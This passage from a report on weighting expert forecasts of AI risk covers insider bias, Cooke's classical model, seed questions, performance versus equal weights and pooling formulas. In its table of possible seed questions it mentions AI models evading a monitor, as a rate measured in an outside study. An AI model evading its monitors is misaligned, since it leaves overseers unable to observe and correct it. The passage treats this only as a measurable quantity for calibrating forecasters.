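A bias of 1 on this scale is large, since it would turn an honest forecast of 5% into 12.5% or 1.9%, depending on its direction. Even with a bias that large, leaving the insider out nearly doubles the error. Equal weights are never far from the best choice in the last two rows, which is useful when nobody knows the size of the bias.

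When the direction and size of the bias are known, the analyst should subtract it and go back to a weight of 0.80. If an insider is known to overstate the log-odds by 1, a forecast of 12.5% should count as 5%. Reducing the weight to 0.44 instead would leave 44% of the bias in the result, in the same direction. Todd's advice to read a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months is a rough correction of this kind for dates. No comparable record exists for forecasts of catastrophe.

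Shared biases matter more in larger panels, because averaging reduces random errors but not a bias that everyone has in common. Suppose a panel has ten insiders who share a bias with a standard deviation of 1, and ten outsiders who have none. The insiders' average should then get only 9% of the weight. If the outsiders share an equally large bias of their own, unrelated to the insiders', the insiders' weight rises to 52%. An organiser who looks for conflicts of interest only among insiders could therefore give them far too little weight.

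The assumption about random error also favors insiders too much on distant questions, where a few months' lead helps little. If insiders and outsiders have the same error variance of 1, the insider's best weight in a panel of two is 0.50 with no insider bias, 0.44 if that bias has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.33 if the standard deviation is 1.

### Disclosure, anonymity, scoring and recusal

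Disclosing a conflict of interest helps only people who know how to adjust for it. Investors could find out which bank had led a share sale, yet Michaely and Womack concluded that the market did not fully allow for the bias. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that only large investors adjusted for it. The organiser of an AI panel is better placed to adjust than a small investor. Insiders and outsiders should both disclose their shareholdings, past and hoped-for employers, sources of funding and previous public forecasts.

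Anonymity removes the fear of offending an employer or an ally. An organiser could measure how much this matters by randomly assigning employees to give either named or anonymous forecasts, then comparing the averages. A difference would suggest that some employees were misstating their views. But anonymity can't correct sincere errors. The mortgage managers studied by Cheng and colleagues were making private decisions with their own money, and they still failed to anticipate the crash.

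Paying for accuracy works best when forecasts will soon be checked. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that analysts with conflicts of interest typically forecast earnings about as accurately as other analysts, and investors could compare these forecasts with results within a year. Even so, the forecasts showed some bias shortly before a company's announcement, when a low forecast helped managers. The prize must also be large enough to outweigh what the forecaster gains from a biased forecast. Under the Brier score, a person who believes 5% but reports 1% loses only 0.0016 points on average. If the organiser paid $10,000 per point, the lie would cost an average of $16, which is trivial compared with the value of an employee's shares. If the forecast is about human extinction, nobody would be alive to collect the prize if the event happened.

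Recusal, or keeping people with a conflict out of the decision, has the best evidence of reducing bias. A 2003 settlement with US regulators made major investment banks separate research from banking, and 12 banks paid more than $1.4 billion (IR Impact, *Analyst settlements and bad banking behavior*, 2014). *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) found that bias fell substantially at the banks covered by the settlement but remained strong at others. Because the settlement imposed both the separation and heavy penalties, the comparison can't show which of them reduced the bias.

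Separation also has drawbacks. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* cites evidence that unusually many leading analysts left the profession after the banks changed their pay. *Conflict or Credibility* argues that the conflicts benefited investors, because favourable research let banks signal good inside information that they couldn't state openly without risking liability. This is hard to reconcile with the poor returns Michaely and Womack found, but the point about signalling is relevant to AI. Employees who can't describe a confidential test result can still use it in their forecasts, and a panel that excludes them loses that information. Excluding employees only from questions about their own company would remove the most direct conflicts, but those are also the questions they know most about.

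## How does Cooke's classical model turn past performance into weights?

Cooke's classical model weights experts by how well they estimate quantities whose true values the organiser knows or will soon learn. It multiplies a score for calibration by a score for informativeness and gives no weight to experts whose calibration is too poor. To use it for AI, an organiser would need at least 15 numerical questions of this kind, called seed questions. Company staff must not have seen the answers, and the answers must not all depend on the general pace of AI progress.

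### Origins in nuclear and aerospace work

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise expert judgement in 1975, according to *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018). It found large differences between experts, which raised the question of how to check and combine their answers. *Fifteen years of expert judgement at TUDelft* (Goossens, Cooke and colleagues) recounts that a Dutch ministry funded a project on the subject at Delft University of Technology in 1987. The following year, Roger Cooke of Delft's mathematics department and two co-authors proposed scoring experts against data (Cooke, Mendel and Thijs, 1988, *Calibration and information in expert resolution; a classical approach*). The model is called "classical" because its calibration score is based on classical hypothesis testing.

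*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) lists 45 expert panels up to 2006. The nuclear studies had 98 experts and more than 20,000 individual estimates, and the aerospace studies had 51 experts and 1,149 estimates. Cooke taught the method in courses for NASA and the US aviation regulator, according to *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*.

Nuclear safety had a similar problem with insiders. American and European authorities each had software that predicted the consequences of a reactor accident. Goossens and Cooke report in *Expert judgement elicitation on probabilistic accident consequence codes* that earlier estimates of the uncertainty in its predictions came mainly from the software's developers, not from specialists in the relevant sciences. In 1991 the authorities began planning a joint study with panels of outside specialists. According to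 CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the study's method combined American and Delft techniques.

Even so, the joint study gave its experts equal weights. Cooke and Goossens call this political consensus, in which each interest group has the same number of experts and the same influence. They distinguish it from a census, which is meant to represent the spread of opinion in a field, as LEAP's raking does. The classical model is meant to produce what they call rational consensus, in which everyone accepts a method that includes a check against data before seeing its result. That would be useful for a panel on AI risk, whose members might agree on a test more easily than on whose judgement to trust.

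### The calibration score

Each expert answers two sets of questions, the seeds and the target questions that the organiser wants answered. For every question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, and if the expert is calibrated, the true values should fall into them with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

Once the answers to the *N* seed questions are known, usually about ten, the organiser works out the share *s* of true values in each interval. The gap between *s* and *p* is

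*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

where an empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The gap is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. If the expert's percentiles are right and the seeds are independent, 2*N* × *I* approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which describes how large such gaps become by chance. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable exceeds the expert's value. A score near 1 means that a calibrated expert would usually do no better, and a score near 0 means that a calibrated expert would almost never do so badly.

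Most experts score poorly. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies with 322 experts, all established in their fields, and found that only 87 scored above 0.05 and about a third scored below 0.0001.

The score doesn't depend on how far an estimate was from the truth. Suppose two people forecast the best FrontierMath score for September 2026, and one gave a 95th percentile of 40% and the other 90%. The actual figure was 94%, above both, so they get the same penalty. Cooke (2008), replying to critics, says the aim is to find accurate and informative distributions, not good single estimates. When he tried weights that rewarded medians close to the truth, the combined medians improved but the distributions became less well calibrated and less informative.

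### Information, weights and the cut-off

For the information score, the organiser compares each expert's distribution with a background distribution, usually one in which every value in a range is equally likely. The range covers all the experts' percentiles and the true value if known, plus 10% at each end, although for percentages the organiser can use 0 to 100. If the expert gives an interval probability *p* and the interval covers a share *r* of the range, the information score for one question is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), summed over the intervals. The expert's overall information score is the average across questions.

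An expert's raw weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The organiser divides each raw weight by the total so that the weights sum to 1, then uses these weights to average the experts' distributions in a linear pool.

To optimise the cut-off, the organiser tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off and scores the resulting pool on the seeds as if it were another expert. The organiser then chooses the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information. Cooke (2022) says in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that this typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. The organiser can instead use a fixed cut-off, typically 0.05 or 0.01, or one low enough to include everybody.

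In 15 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, optimisation gave one expert all the weight. On an AI panel, that expert could be an employee of a frontier company, which many officials would find hard to accept. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) argue that experts with zero weight are still useful because their answers help set the background range. They add that the weighted experts have often already contributed what the others know. The pool may therefore lose little accuracy, but this would hardly reassure a group whose members all had zero weight.

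These are global weights, which stay the same for every question. Item weights keep each expert's calibration score fixed but use a separate information score for each question, so an expert who gives a wide interval on one topic has less influence there.

### Two experts on ten seeds

In the invented example below, the answer to every seed question is a percentage. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert gives the same three percentile values for every question. Experts A and B both give a median of 50, but B's intervals are a tenth as wide.

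| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 30, 50, 70 | 48, 50, 52 |
| True values in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| 2*N* × *I* | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 2.58 |
| Product | 0.456 | 0.0046 |
| Weight with no cut-off | 99% | 1% |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

About one true value should have fallen outside B's 5th and 95th percentiles, but six did. B's narrow intervals make B's information score almost five times A's, but A's calibration score is about 460 times B's. B would need an information score of about 250 to get the same weight as A. The highest information score Hanea and Nane found among more than 300 experts was 3.81.

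A's 0.83 is the best possible calibration score with ten seeds, because a perfect score would require half a true value in some intervals. Small differences below that maximum mean little. Hanea and Nane describe an expert who scores 0.83 and another whose answers are identical except that four medians equal the true values. The method counts a true value that equals the median as below it, so the second expert's counts are 1, 6, 2 and 1, and the score falls to 0.39. An expert whose ten medians all equalled the true values would score about 0.001.

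Hanea and Nane therefore advise against reading much into differences between scores above 0.05. But the weights are proportional to those scores, so an expert who scores 0.83 gets more than twice the weight of an equally informative expert who scores 0.39.

### Does the rule reward honest answers?

Cooke designed the weights so that, over many seeds, experts maximize their expected weight by stating percentiles they believe. Intervals that are too narrow miss too many true values, while those that are too wide miss too few and also lower the information score. Cooke and Goossens reject the simpler approach of choosing the weights that give the best pool on the seeds. They found that in real data such weights often do not match the experts' individual performance, and using them could also tempt experts to slant their answers.

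The guarantee holds only in the long run. An expert whose intervals are so wide that they contain every true value, with half the values on each side of the expert's medians, gets a calibration score of 0.55 on ten seeds, 0.24 on 20 and 0.04 on 40. With ten seeds, the main penalty for excessive caution is therefore the lower information score. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asks whether experts have an incentive to be honest about each quantity. They do not always have one, since the cautious expert could raise the calibration score from 0.55 to 0.83 by deliberately placing one interval above the true value and another below it.

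For a panel with conflicts of interest, the larger problem is that calibration depends only on the seeds. An employee who wants to play down a risk can answer the seeds honestly, earn a high weight and then bias the target answers. Item weights make this worse, because narrowing an interval from A's width to B's on a target question multiplies the expert's raw weight on that question by almost five, and the organiser may never learn the true value. Global weights limit this. Mixing seeds about the near future with the targets also helps, since experts can't easily tell which answers will be scored.

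### Seed questions for AI

A good seed question resembles the target questions in subject and form, and no expert is certain of its answer. Hanea and Nane prefer predictions from the same field, such as figures in an official report due the next month. Past values from the same field, or predictions from a neighbouring one, are reasonable substitutes, and past values from a neighbouring field are a last resort.

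General-knowledge questions can't replace questions from the experts' own field. Colson and Cooke say that experts do no better than other people on questions such as the population of Venice, and that such questions don't predict how well experts will do in their field. Technical questions can reveal expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students on both calibration and information.

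In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, the calibration questions closely matched the target questions. Nine experts estimated fish catches, spending on sport fishing and similar quantities for 2006, before US agencies published the figures. The target questions included the same quantities for 2025. The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion.

The table suggests seeds for a panel on AI risk.

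| Possible seed | Who would have an advantage |
|---|---|
| METR's time horizon for a model that a company has trained but not released | Staff of that company |
| A frontier company's revenue next quarter | Staff of that company |
| A new downloadable model's score on a test that the organiser keeps private | Machine-learning researchers, including lab staff |
| The share of runs in which a model evades a monitor, in an unpublished outside study | Safety researchers, including those at labs |
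| Losses from cybercrime in the next official report | Security specialists |
| The change in task time in an unpublished trial of AI tools | Economists and software specialists |
| The number of AI laws that US states pass next quarter | Policy researchers |

Lab staff would have an advantage on the first four seeds. On the private test and the monitoring study, it would come from understanding how models behave, which is what a seed should measure. But on an unreleased model or their own company's revenue, they may already have seen the answer. An employee who knew all ten answers could put five medians slightly above the truth and five slightly below. With intervals as narrow as B's, this person would earn about three times A's weight without showing any skill at judging uncertainty. The organiser should leave out seeds whose answers staff may have seen, or make sure they concern companies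 with no staff on the panel.

The mix of topics matters as much as the individual questions. If most seed questions are about benchmark scores, people who follow benchmarks closely will get the most weight, even on questions about how governments respond to an accident. Hanea and Nane recommend a balanced set of seeds for each discipline involved, or separate panels. Cybersecurity already has examples of seeds. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) includes a question to security experts about the number of new types of ransomware in the past year.

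In online surveys such as LEAP, participants can look up the answers to seed questions about past values. Hanea and Nane say that experts answering remotely should work through such seeds with a facilitator present, on a video call if necessary. Seeds about future events avoid this problem, but the organiser has to wait for the results before calculating weights. Even well-chosen seeds resolve within months, and success on them may not carry over to risks decades away.

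### Yes-or-no risks

The usual version of the classical model works only for numerical quantities, but most questions about AI risk are about whether something will happen. In LEAP's Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for probabilities of catastrophes, democratic backsliding and government restrictions on AI models. It also asked about financial losses from cybercrime, which are a numerical quantity.

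The classical model also has a version for yes-or-no events. Experts sort events into groups with set probabilities, such as 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and the organiser checks how often the events in each group happen. Hanea and Nane say that this version has seldom been used and needs many more seeds. Suppose an expert puts ten events in the 10% group when each has a 30% chance of happening. There is still about a 15% chance that at most one of them happens, which would make the expert look well calibrated.

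An organiser might instead calculate weights from experts' answers to numerical seed questions and apply those weights to the experts' probabilities of catastrophe. Hanea and Nane advise against mixing the two types of question, because skill at one kind of judgement may not carry over to another. They cite studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

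Some risks can be restated as numbers, such as annual losses from AI-enabled fraud, but counts of rare disasters do not work well. If asked how many AI incidents will kill at least 50 people next year, many experts would give zero for both the 5th percentile and the median, which the method does not allow. Extinction has no useful numerical version.

In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) objects to adding up scores from separate questions, as one would with Brier scores, the obvious alternative for yes-or-no seed questions. In his example, two forecasters each predict rain on 1,000 days, using probabilities from 5% to 95% equally often. One is perfectly calibrated. It never rains on days when the other gives less than a 50% chance, and it always rains on the rest. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.083 against 0.168.

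Cooke regards this as a defect, but someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would do better with the second forecaster. His objection is stronger when a decision depends on the exact probability, as it does for an official who would fund a programme if the risk were 10% but not if it were 2%.

### How many seeds are enough?

Ten seed questions are enough to identify only large differences between experts. In Cooke's comparison, a severely overconfident expert, whose 90% intervals contain the truth 60% of the time, gets a higher calibration score than a calibrated expert 24% of the time with five seeds and 14% with ten. A single seed can also change the weights greatly. In one study with 23 seeds, removing one could move the leading expert's weight from 77% to anywhere between 41% and 100%.

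*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Clemen's view that the method probably needs more than ten calibration questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 when there are up to 35 target questions and the experts have a day or more. Goossens and colleagues report that past studies took between a few hours and a week of each expert's time, and between a month and a year of work in total.

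Related seed questions add less information than independent ones. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, re-examined three studies on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, whose seeds measured similar quantities in different regions and years. Under the paper's main assumptions, sets of 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Other reasonable assumptions gave figures from about 8 to 15.

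AI benchmarks could be much worse. The table applies Calleo's formula to 20 seed questions, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between experts' errors on questions about the same topic and no correlation between topics.

| How the 20 seeds are divided | Equivalent number of independent seeds |
|---|---|
| One topic, such as benchmark scores | About 2 |
| Five topics with four seeds each | About 8 |
| Ten topics with two seeds each | Between 13 and 14 |

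Using related seeds also puts generalists at an unfair disadvantage. When a whole field moves faster than expected, a calibrated person with little special knowledge misses many answers in the same direction and looks badly calibrated. In Calleo's simulations with the strongest dependence, 25.5% of calibrated generalists scored below 0.05, when only about 5% should have. On a panel that used only benchmark seeds, superforecasters could lose most of their weight because of one surprise about the pace of AI.

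Calleo's correction reduced that share to about 9%, but it also missed more of the experts who really were miscalibrated and often made the pooled forecasts slightly less accurate. Choosing seeds from more topics is therefore better than correcting the scores afterwards. Calleo also recommends recording each seed's region, period and type of quantity, so that analysts can later estimate how much independent evidence the set contained.

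## Do performance weights predict better than equal weights?

Performance weights usually score higher than equal weights, mainly because they give narrower ranges. The advantage shrinks considerably when researchers test the weights on questions not used to set them. Panels on AI risk meet few of the conditions under which performance weights help, so equal weights are the safer starting point. Researchers could still use seed questions to identify members whose estimates are very unreliable.

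### Scores on the questions that set the weights

Cooke's performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of the 45 panels completed by 2006, as measured by the combined score, which is calibration multiplied by information. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report the same result for 32 of 33 later panels. In those panels, the performance-weighted pool typically scored 3.4 times as high as the equally weighted one. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* points out that this comparison favours Cooke's method, because the same score on the same questions also sets the weights.

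Poor calibration among individual experts is a weaker reason for unequal weights than it seems, because averaging removes much of the problem. Fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 later panels had calibration scores above 0.05, but the equally weighted pool scored above 0.05 in all but one panel. Overconfident experts tend to put their narrow ranges in different places, so an average of their distributions covers more of the possibilities.

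The exception was the Great Lakes study of invasive species, where the equally weighted pool scored 0.044. Performance weighting raised the score to 0.93 by giving seven of the nine experts no weight. But Colson and Cooke note in their 2018 review that both pools gave similar median estimates of the damage. The main difference was that equal weights produced 90% ranges 34% wider on average. An official who wanted a single central estimate would have gained little from performance weights.

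### Tests on new questions

In 2008, Clemen asked how the method would perform on questions that had not been used to set the weights. Researchers can seldom test this on the target questions. Colson and Cooke say the answers to those questions later became known in only two of the 45 early panels and in none of the 33 later ones. Researchers instead divide the seed questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to test the result.

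Clemen removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Lin and Cheng applied this approach to more panels (*The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, 2009). Cooke split the seeds in half and used each half to predict the other (*Response to discussants*, 2008). Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every possible split (*The effect of the number of seed variables*, 2014), while Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the seeds. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the 80% test to 49 panels, including most or all of the same 33 (*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, 2020).

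| Test | Panels | Seeds used to set the weights | Wins for performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | All but one | 9 |
| Lin and Cheng | 40 | All but one | No significant difference |
| Cooke | 13 | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | Every possible share | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 80% | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 80% | 42 |

An earlier test by Lin and Cheng on 28 panels favoured performance weights. Cooke reports large differences between the scores in their two papers and those in the original studies, so their results may contain errors.

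Cooke also objects that removing one seed at a time puts performance weights at an unfair disadvantage, and illustrates this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert always gives heads an 80% chance and another always gives it 20%. Both have performed equally well, so they get equal weights and their pooled forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled forecast gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. When this is repeated for each of ten tosses, the combined probability of the actual results is almost 90 times lower than under equal weights. The objection is sound, but the example also shows how far a single result can move the weights.

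The tests that favour performance weights have weaknesses too. Cooke calculates that 20 wins in 26 comparisons would happen by chance only 0.12% of the time, but each panel supplied two comparisons with the same experts. Performance weights won both comparisons in nine panels, lost both in two and won one in the other two. Counting each panel once and leaving out the ties raises the probability to about 3%. Eggstaff and colleagues split some large panels into several smaller ones that shared experts. Excluding these smaller panels and any that also appear in their own data, Colson and Cooke count 31 wins in 40.

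Setting weights on 80% of the seeds leaves only two of ten for the test, which is too few to measure calibration well. If both true values fall inside a pool's 90% range but on the same side of its median, the pool's calibration score is 0.36. If one of them falls outside the range, the score is 0.19. The performance-weighted pools had about twice the information of the equal-weighted pools, so they could miss one of the two answers and still get about the same combined score as an equal-weighted pool that missed neither.

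On new questions, the typical advantage of performance weights in combined score fell from 3.4 times to 1.4 times in the 33 panels, and it was 1.6 times in the 49. In the larger set, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5, so neither figure is bad. The evidence for an advantage is strong, because performance weights won in 42 of the 49 panels, which would happen by chance only about once in 5.5 million tries. But the advantage comes mostly from narrower ranges, which are less useful to an official who mainly worries about an outcome outside the range.

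Results for single panels are much less reliable. A panel labelled Nebraska was the only one of the 33 where performance weights scored worse than equal weights on the questions used to set them, yet in that panel they scored better on new questions. In a panel labelled San Diego, performance weights scored 0.61 on the original questions, against 0.36 for equal weights, but less than half as much as equal weights on new ones.

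Other measures also tend to favour performance weights, though by less. Cooke and colleagues compared single best estimates with the true values. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as those from the equally weighted pool's median, and 1.65 times as large as those from the performance-weighted pool's median. Most of the improvement came from combining the experts' whole distributions instead of averaging their medians. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by about 12%, apparently on the same questions used to set the weights.

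*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) re-examined the 45 early panels using the log score, which rewards a pool for giving high probability to the true value. It found a 99.9% probability that a Bayesian way of combining experts was better on average than equal weights, but only a 66% probability that it was better than performance weights. This suggests that performance weights also beat equal weights on the log score, though the figures don't compare the two directly. The choice of measure still matters, because *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) applied five measures to 6,864 estimates from 49 panels and found that they behaved differently.

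### Are differences between experts due to chance?

Equal weights would be the obvious choice if experts' scores differed only by luck, which Cooke and colleagues call the random expert hypothesis. To test it, they shuffled each panel 1,000 times, each time randomly assigning the answers to every seed question to invented experts. If luck explained the scores, about 2.5 of the 49 panels should have had an average calibration score higher than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Cooke and colleagues estimate that chance could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

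The test detected bad experts more clearly than good ones, since the lowest scores in the real panels were harder to explain by chance than the highest. This fits *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), which used Cooke's weights to combine answers from language models. In that study, plain averages were competitive when every model was strong, and the weights had their clearest advantage when the panel included unreliable models.

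A ranking of panelists may not last even if it reflects more than chance. While AI progress is fast, a panelist who always expects fast progress will do well on every benchmark question, and a shuffling test will correctly rule out luck on separate questions as the explanation. But a slow year could reverse the ranking. Calleo examined how much such a shared cause could matter in 45 published panels. Counting the seed questions as between half and four-fifths of their actual number shifted more than 5% of the total weight in 29% to 44% of the panels.

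Cooke and colleagues also give an extreme example of how much the weights can depend on a few seeds, from a 2018 ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 seeds. They calculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 seeds. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them received all the weight with some sets and none with others.

### Weights from reputation and track record

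Some alternatives need no seed questions. An organiser could weight researchers by citation count, but Colson and Cooke cite a comparison in which such weights sometimes produced pools with unacceptably poor calibration. In AI, citation weights would also disadvantage company staff whose work is secret. An organiser could instead use peer ratings, but Burgman and colleagues found that these did not significantly predict accuracy, and Colson and Cooke cite another study in which experts' rankings of one another matched their performance poorly.

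Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, compared several methods using 58 experts' answers to 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Some individuals did better than their group's average, but reputation again did not predict which ones. Cooke's optimised weights and equal weights both had a median calibration score of 0.36 across the eight groups. Performance weights produced more informative judgments, but Hemming and colleagues tested them only on the questions used to set them. They conclude that performance weights can help but are not guaranteed to.

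Past accuracy in a tournament is better evidence than reputation. Colson and Cooke observe that choosing superforecasters amounts to giving zero weight to about 98% of participants. The Good Judgment Project could do this because it had thousands of participants and years of results. Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* points out that panels in science and engineering have neither.

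The psychologists David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed measuring how much each person improves the crowd's forecast. The organiser scores the crowd with and without each person, then gives weight only to those who improve the score on average. Suppose two people give an event a 60% chance, a third gives it 90%, and the event happens. The average is 70%, for a Brier score of 0.09. Without the third person, the average would be 60% and the score 0.16, so this person improved the score by 0.07. Without one of the others, the average would be 75% and the score 0.0625, so each of them made the score worse by 0.0275. This method would give a lot of weight to an insider who disagreed with the crowd and was right, but none to an accurate person who repeated the crowd's view.

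Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick suggested the simpler rule of ranking people by recent accuracy and taking an unweighted average of about the top five. If people's errors are independent and equally large, averaging five forecasts removes 80% of the error variance and averaging 50 removes 98%. The last 45 people therefore add little, and they could make the average worse if they are much less accurate. An average of five people also depends less on any one person than an average using Cooke's optimised weights often does. However, five people chosen for forecasting AI benchmarks well might share the same optimism about the pace of progress.

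*Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) compared ten methods on data from M5, a competition to forecast retail sales. The paper's own method, which uses both past and current forecasts, came first, and weights based on the variance of past errors came second. A plain average came fourth, ahead of weights based on each forecaster's contribution, which came sixth. The best individual forecaster came eighth, and a machine-learning method that learned its own weights came last.

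### Why a plain average is hard to beat

Economists have long found that simple averages of forecasts often predict as well as, or better than, averages with weights estimated from past accuracy. They call this the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that errors in estimating the weights reduce accuracy more than perfect weights would improve it.

Suppose two forecasters make independent errors, with a variance of 1 for the better forecaster and *v* for the other. If the better one gets a weight of *w*, the combined forecast has an expected squared error of *w*² + (1 − *w*)²*v*. The best weight is *v*/(1 + *v*), and missing it by *d* adds (1 + *v*)*d*² to the error. The analyst has to estimate both variances from past results. The table shows the expected squared error for a small and a large difference in skill, assuming normally distributed errors.

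| How the analyst sets the weights | Variances 1 and 1.5 | Variances 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| Estimated from 5 past results | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Estimated from 10 past results | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Estimated from 50 past results | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0.60 | 0.80 |

If two forecasters' errors have variances of 1 and 1.5, the weaker forecaster's typical error is 22% larger. Even perfect weights would reduce the combined error by only 4% compared with equal weights, and estimated weights need about 23 past results to do better than equal ones. With variances of 1 and 4, the weaker forecaster's typical error is twice as large, and five results are enough. A panel of 100 people needs far more data because the analyst has to estimate 99 weights instead of one.

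Estimation error may not explain the whole puzzle. In simulations from *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), estimated weights did only slightly worse than equal weights even when equal weights were ideal. Estimating the weights from 16 past forecasts instead of 125 also made a fairly small difference.

Past accuracy also becomes a poor guide when forecasters' skill or the panel's membership changes. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) studies inflation surveys in which no forecaster took part every quarter. It uses equal weights as its main benchmark because they are hard to beat, and notes that weights based on recent errors are sensitive to forecasters joining and leaving.

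### Do AI panels meet the conditions?

Performance weights help most when a panel has many independent seeds that resemble the target questions, and when its members differ greatly in lasting skill. AI panels could easily collect seeds, since surveys such as LEAP include many questions that resolve within a year or two, but independent seeds are harder to get. Calleo shows that if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent ones. In the two-person example above, 15 results are too few for performance weights to help when typical errors differ by 22%, but more than enough when they differ twofold. Detecting small differences in calibration would take far more results. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 requires 1,546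 judgements.

Differences in skill between groups seem too small or too changeable to justify unequal group weights. The XPT's groups were about equally accurate overall, and the experts' lead on AI may not last now that superforecasters have revised their views. Skill probably varies more between individuals than between groups, and LEAP's organisers could measure this as more of their questions resolve.

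The most doubtful condition is the seeds' relevance, because forecasting next year's benchmark scores requires different knowledge from forecasting whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity. The format of AI surveys is another concern. Almost all of the 33 later panels met in person, and Colson and Cooke report that experts on World Health Organization panels, who answered remotely, performed worse, possibly because of the format. Online surveys of AI experts may have the same problem.

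For now, the best use of seed questions on an AI panel is probably to exclude members who score extremely badly, whatever their employer, and weight the rest equally. This relies on the differences that Cooke and colleagues could detect most clearly, and it avoids giving one person all the weight. The organiser should set the threshold for exclusion before seeing any scores, and set it low enough that one surprise about the pace of AI can't remove most of the superforecasters or most of the insiders.

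## Which formula should combine the probabilities?

When groups disagree widely about a rare event, the formula that combines their forecasts matters about as much as the weights. Averaging forecasts of 20%, 3% and 0.4% gives 7.8%, while averaging them on the log-odds scale gives 3.0%. The better choice depends on why the groups disagree. Pushing the average towards 0 or 100% has improved forecasts in geopolitical tournaments, but it is risky for AI catastrophes, which have no known base rate. Because colleagues tend to make the same errors, an organiser should usually combine the forecasts within each group before combining the groups.

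### The linear pool, the median and the geometric mean of odds

The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities. If each group has a probability *p* and a weight *w*, and the weights add up to 1, the pooled probability is

*P* = Σ *wp*.

The geometric mean of odds takes the same average on the log-odds scale:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = Σ *w* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

With three equal weights, the geometric mean of the odds is the cube root of their product. Forecasts of 20%, 3% and 0.4% have odds of 0.25, 0.0309 and 0.0040. The cube root of their product is 0.0314, which is a probability of 3.0%. The median is also 3%, but a group with more than half the weight would determine the median by itself.

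The table shows how the other two formulas respond to different weights in this invented case.

| Weights for the 20%, 3% and 0.4% groups | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 10.9% | 5.0% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 6.0% | 1.8% |

Favouring the group with the highest estimates instead of the lowest raises the linear pool by a factor of 1.8 and the geometric mean by a factor of 2.7. With equal weights, switching formulas changes the answer by a factor of 2.6, so an official who would fund a programme at a probability of 5% would do so under one formula but not the other.

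Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) prove in *Every pooling rule has its world* that, for any two forecasts, the equally weighted versions of both formulas give probabilities on the same side of 50%. Counting how often each formula is on the right side would therefore not show which is better. The difference shows up only in scores that depend on the exact probability, or in decisions with a much lower threshold.

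### Which group dominates

High forecasts dominate the linear pool. In the example, the group that forecast 20% supplies about 85% of the total. One expert similarly dominated the average in a seismic hazard study. Forecasts near zero can dominate the geometric mean. In the next table, one group's forecast changes at a time and the weights stay equal.

| Change | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
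|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 3.0% | 3% |
| Highest group says 40% | 14.5% | 4.2% | 3% |
| Lowest group says 0.04% | 7.7% | 1.4% | 3% |
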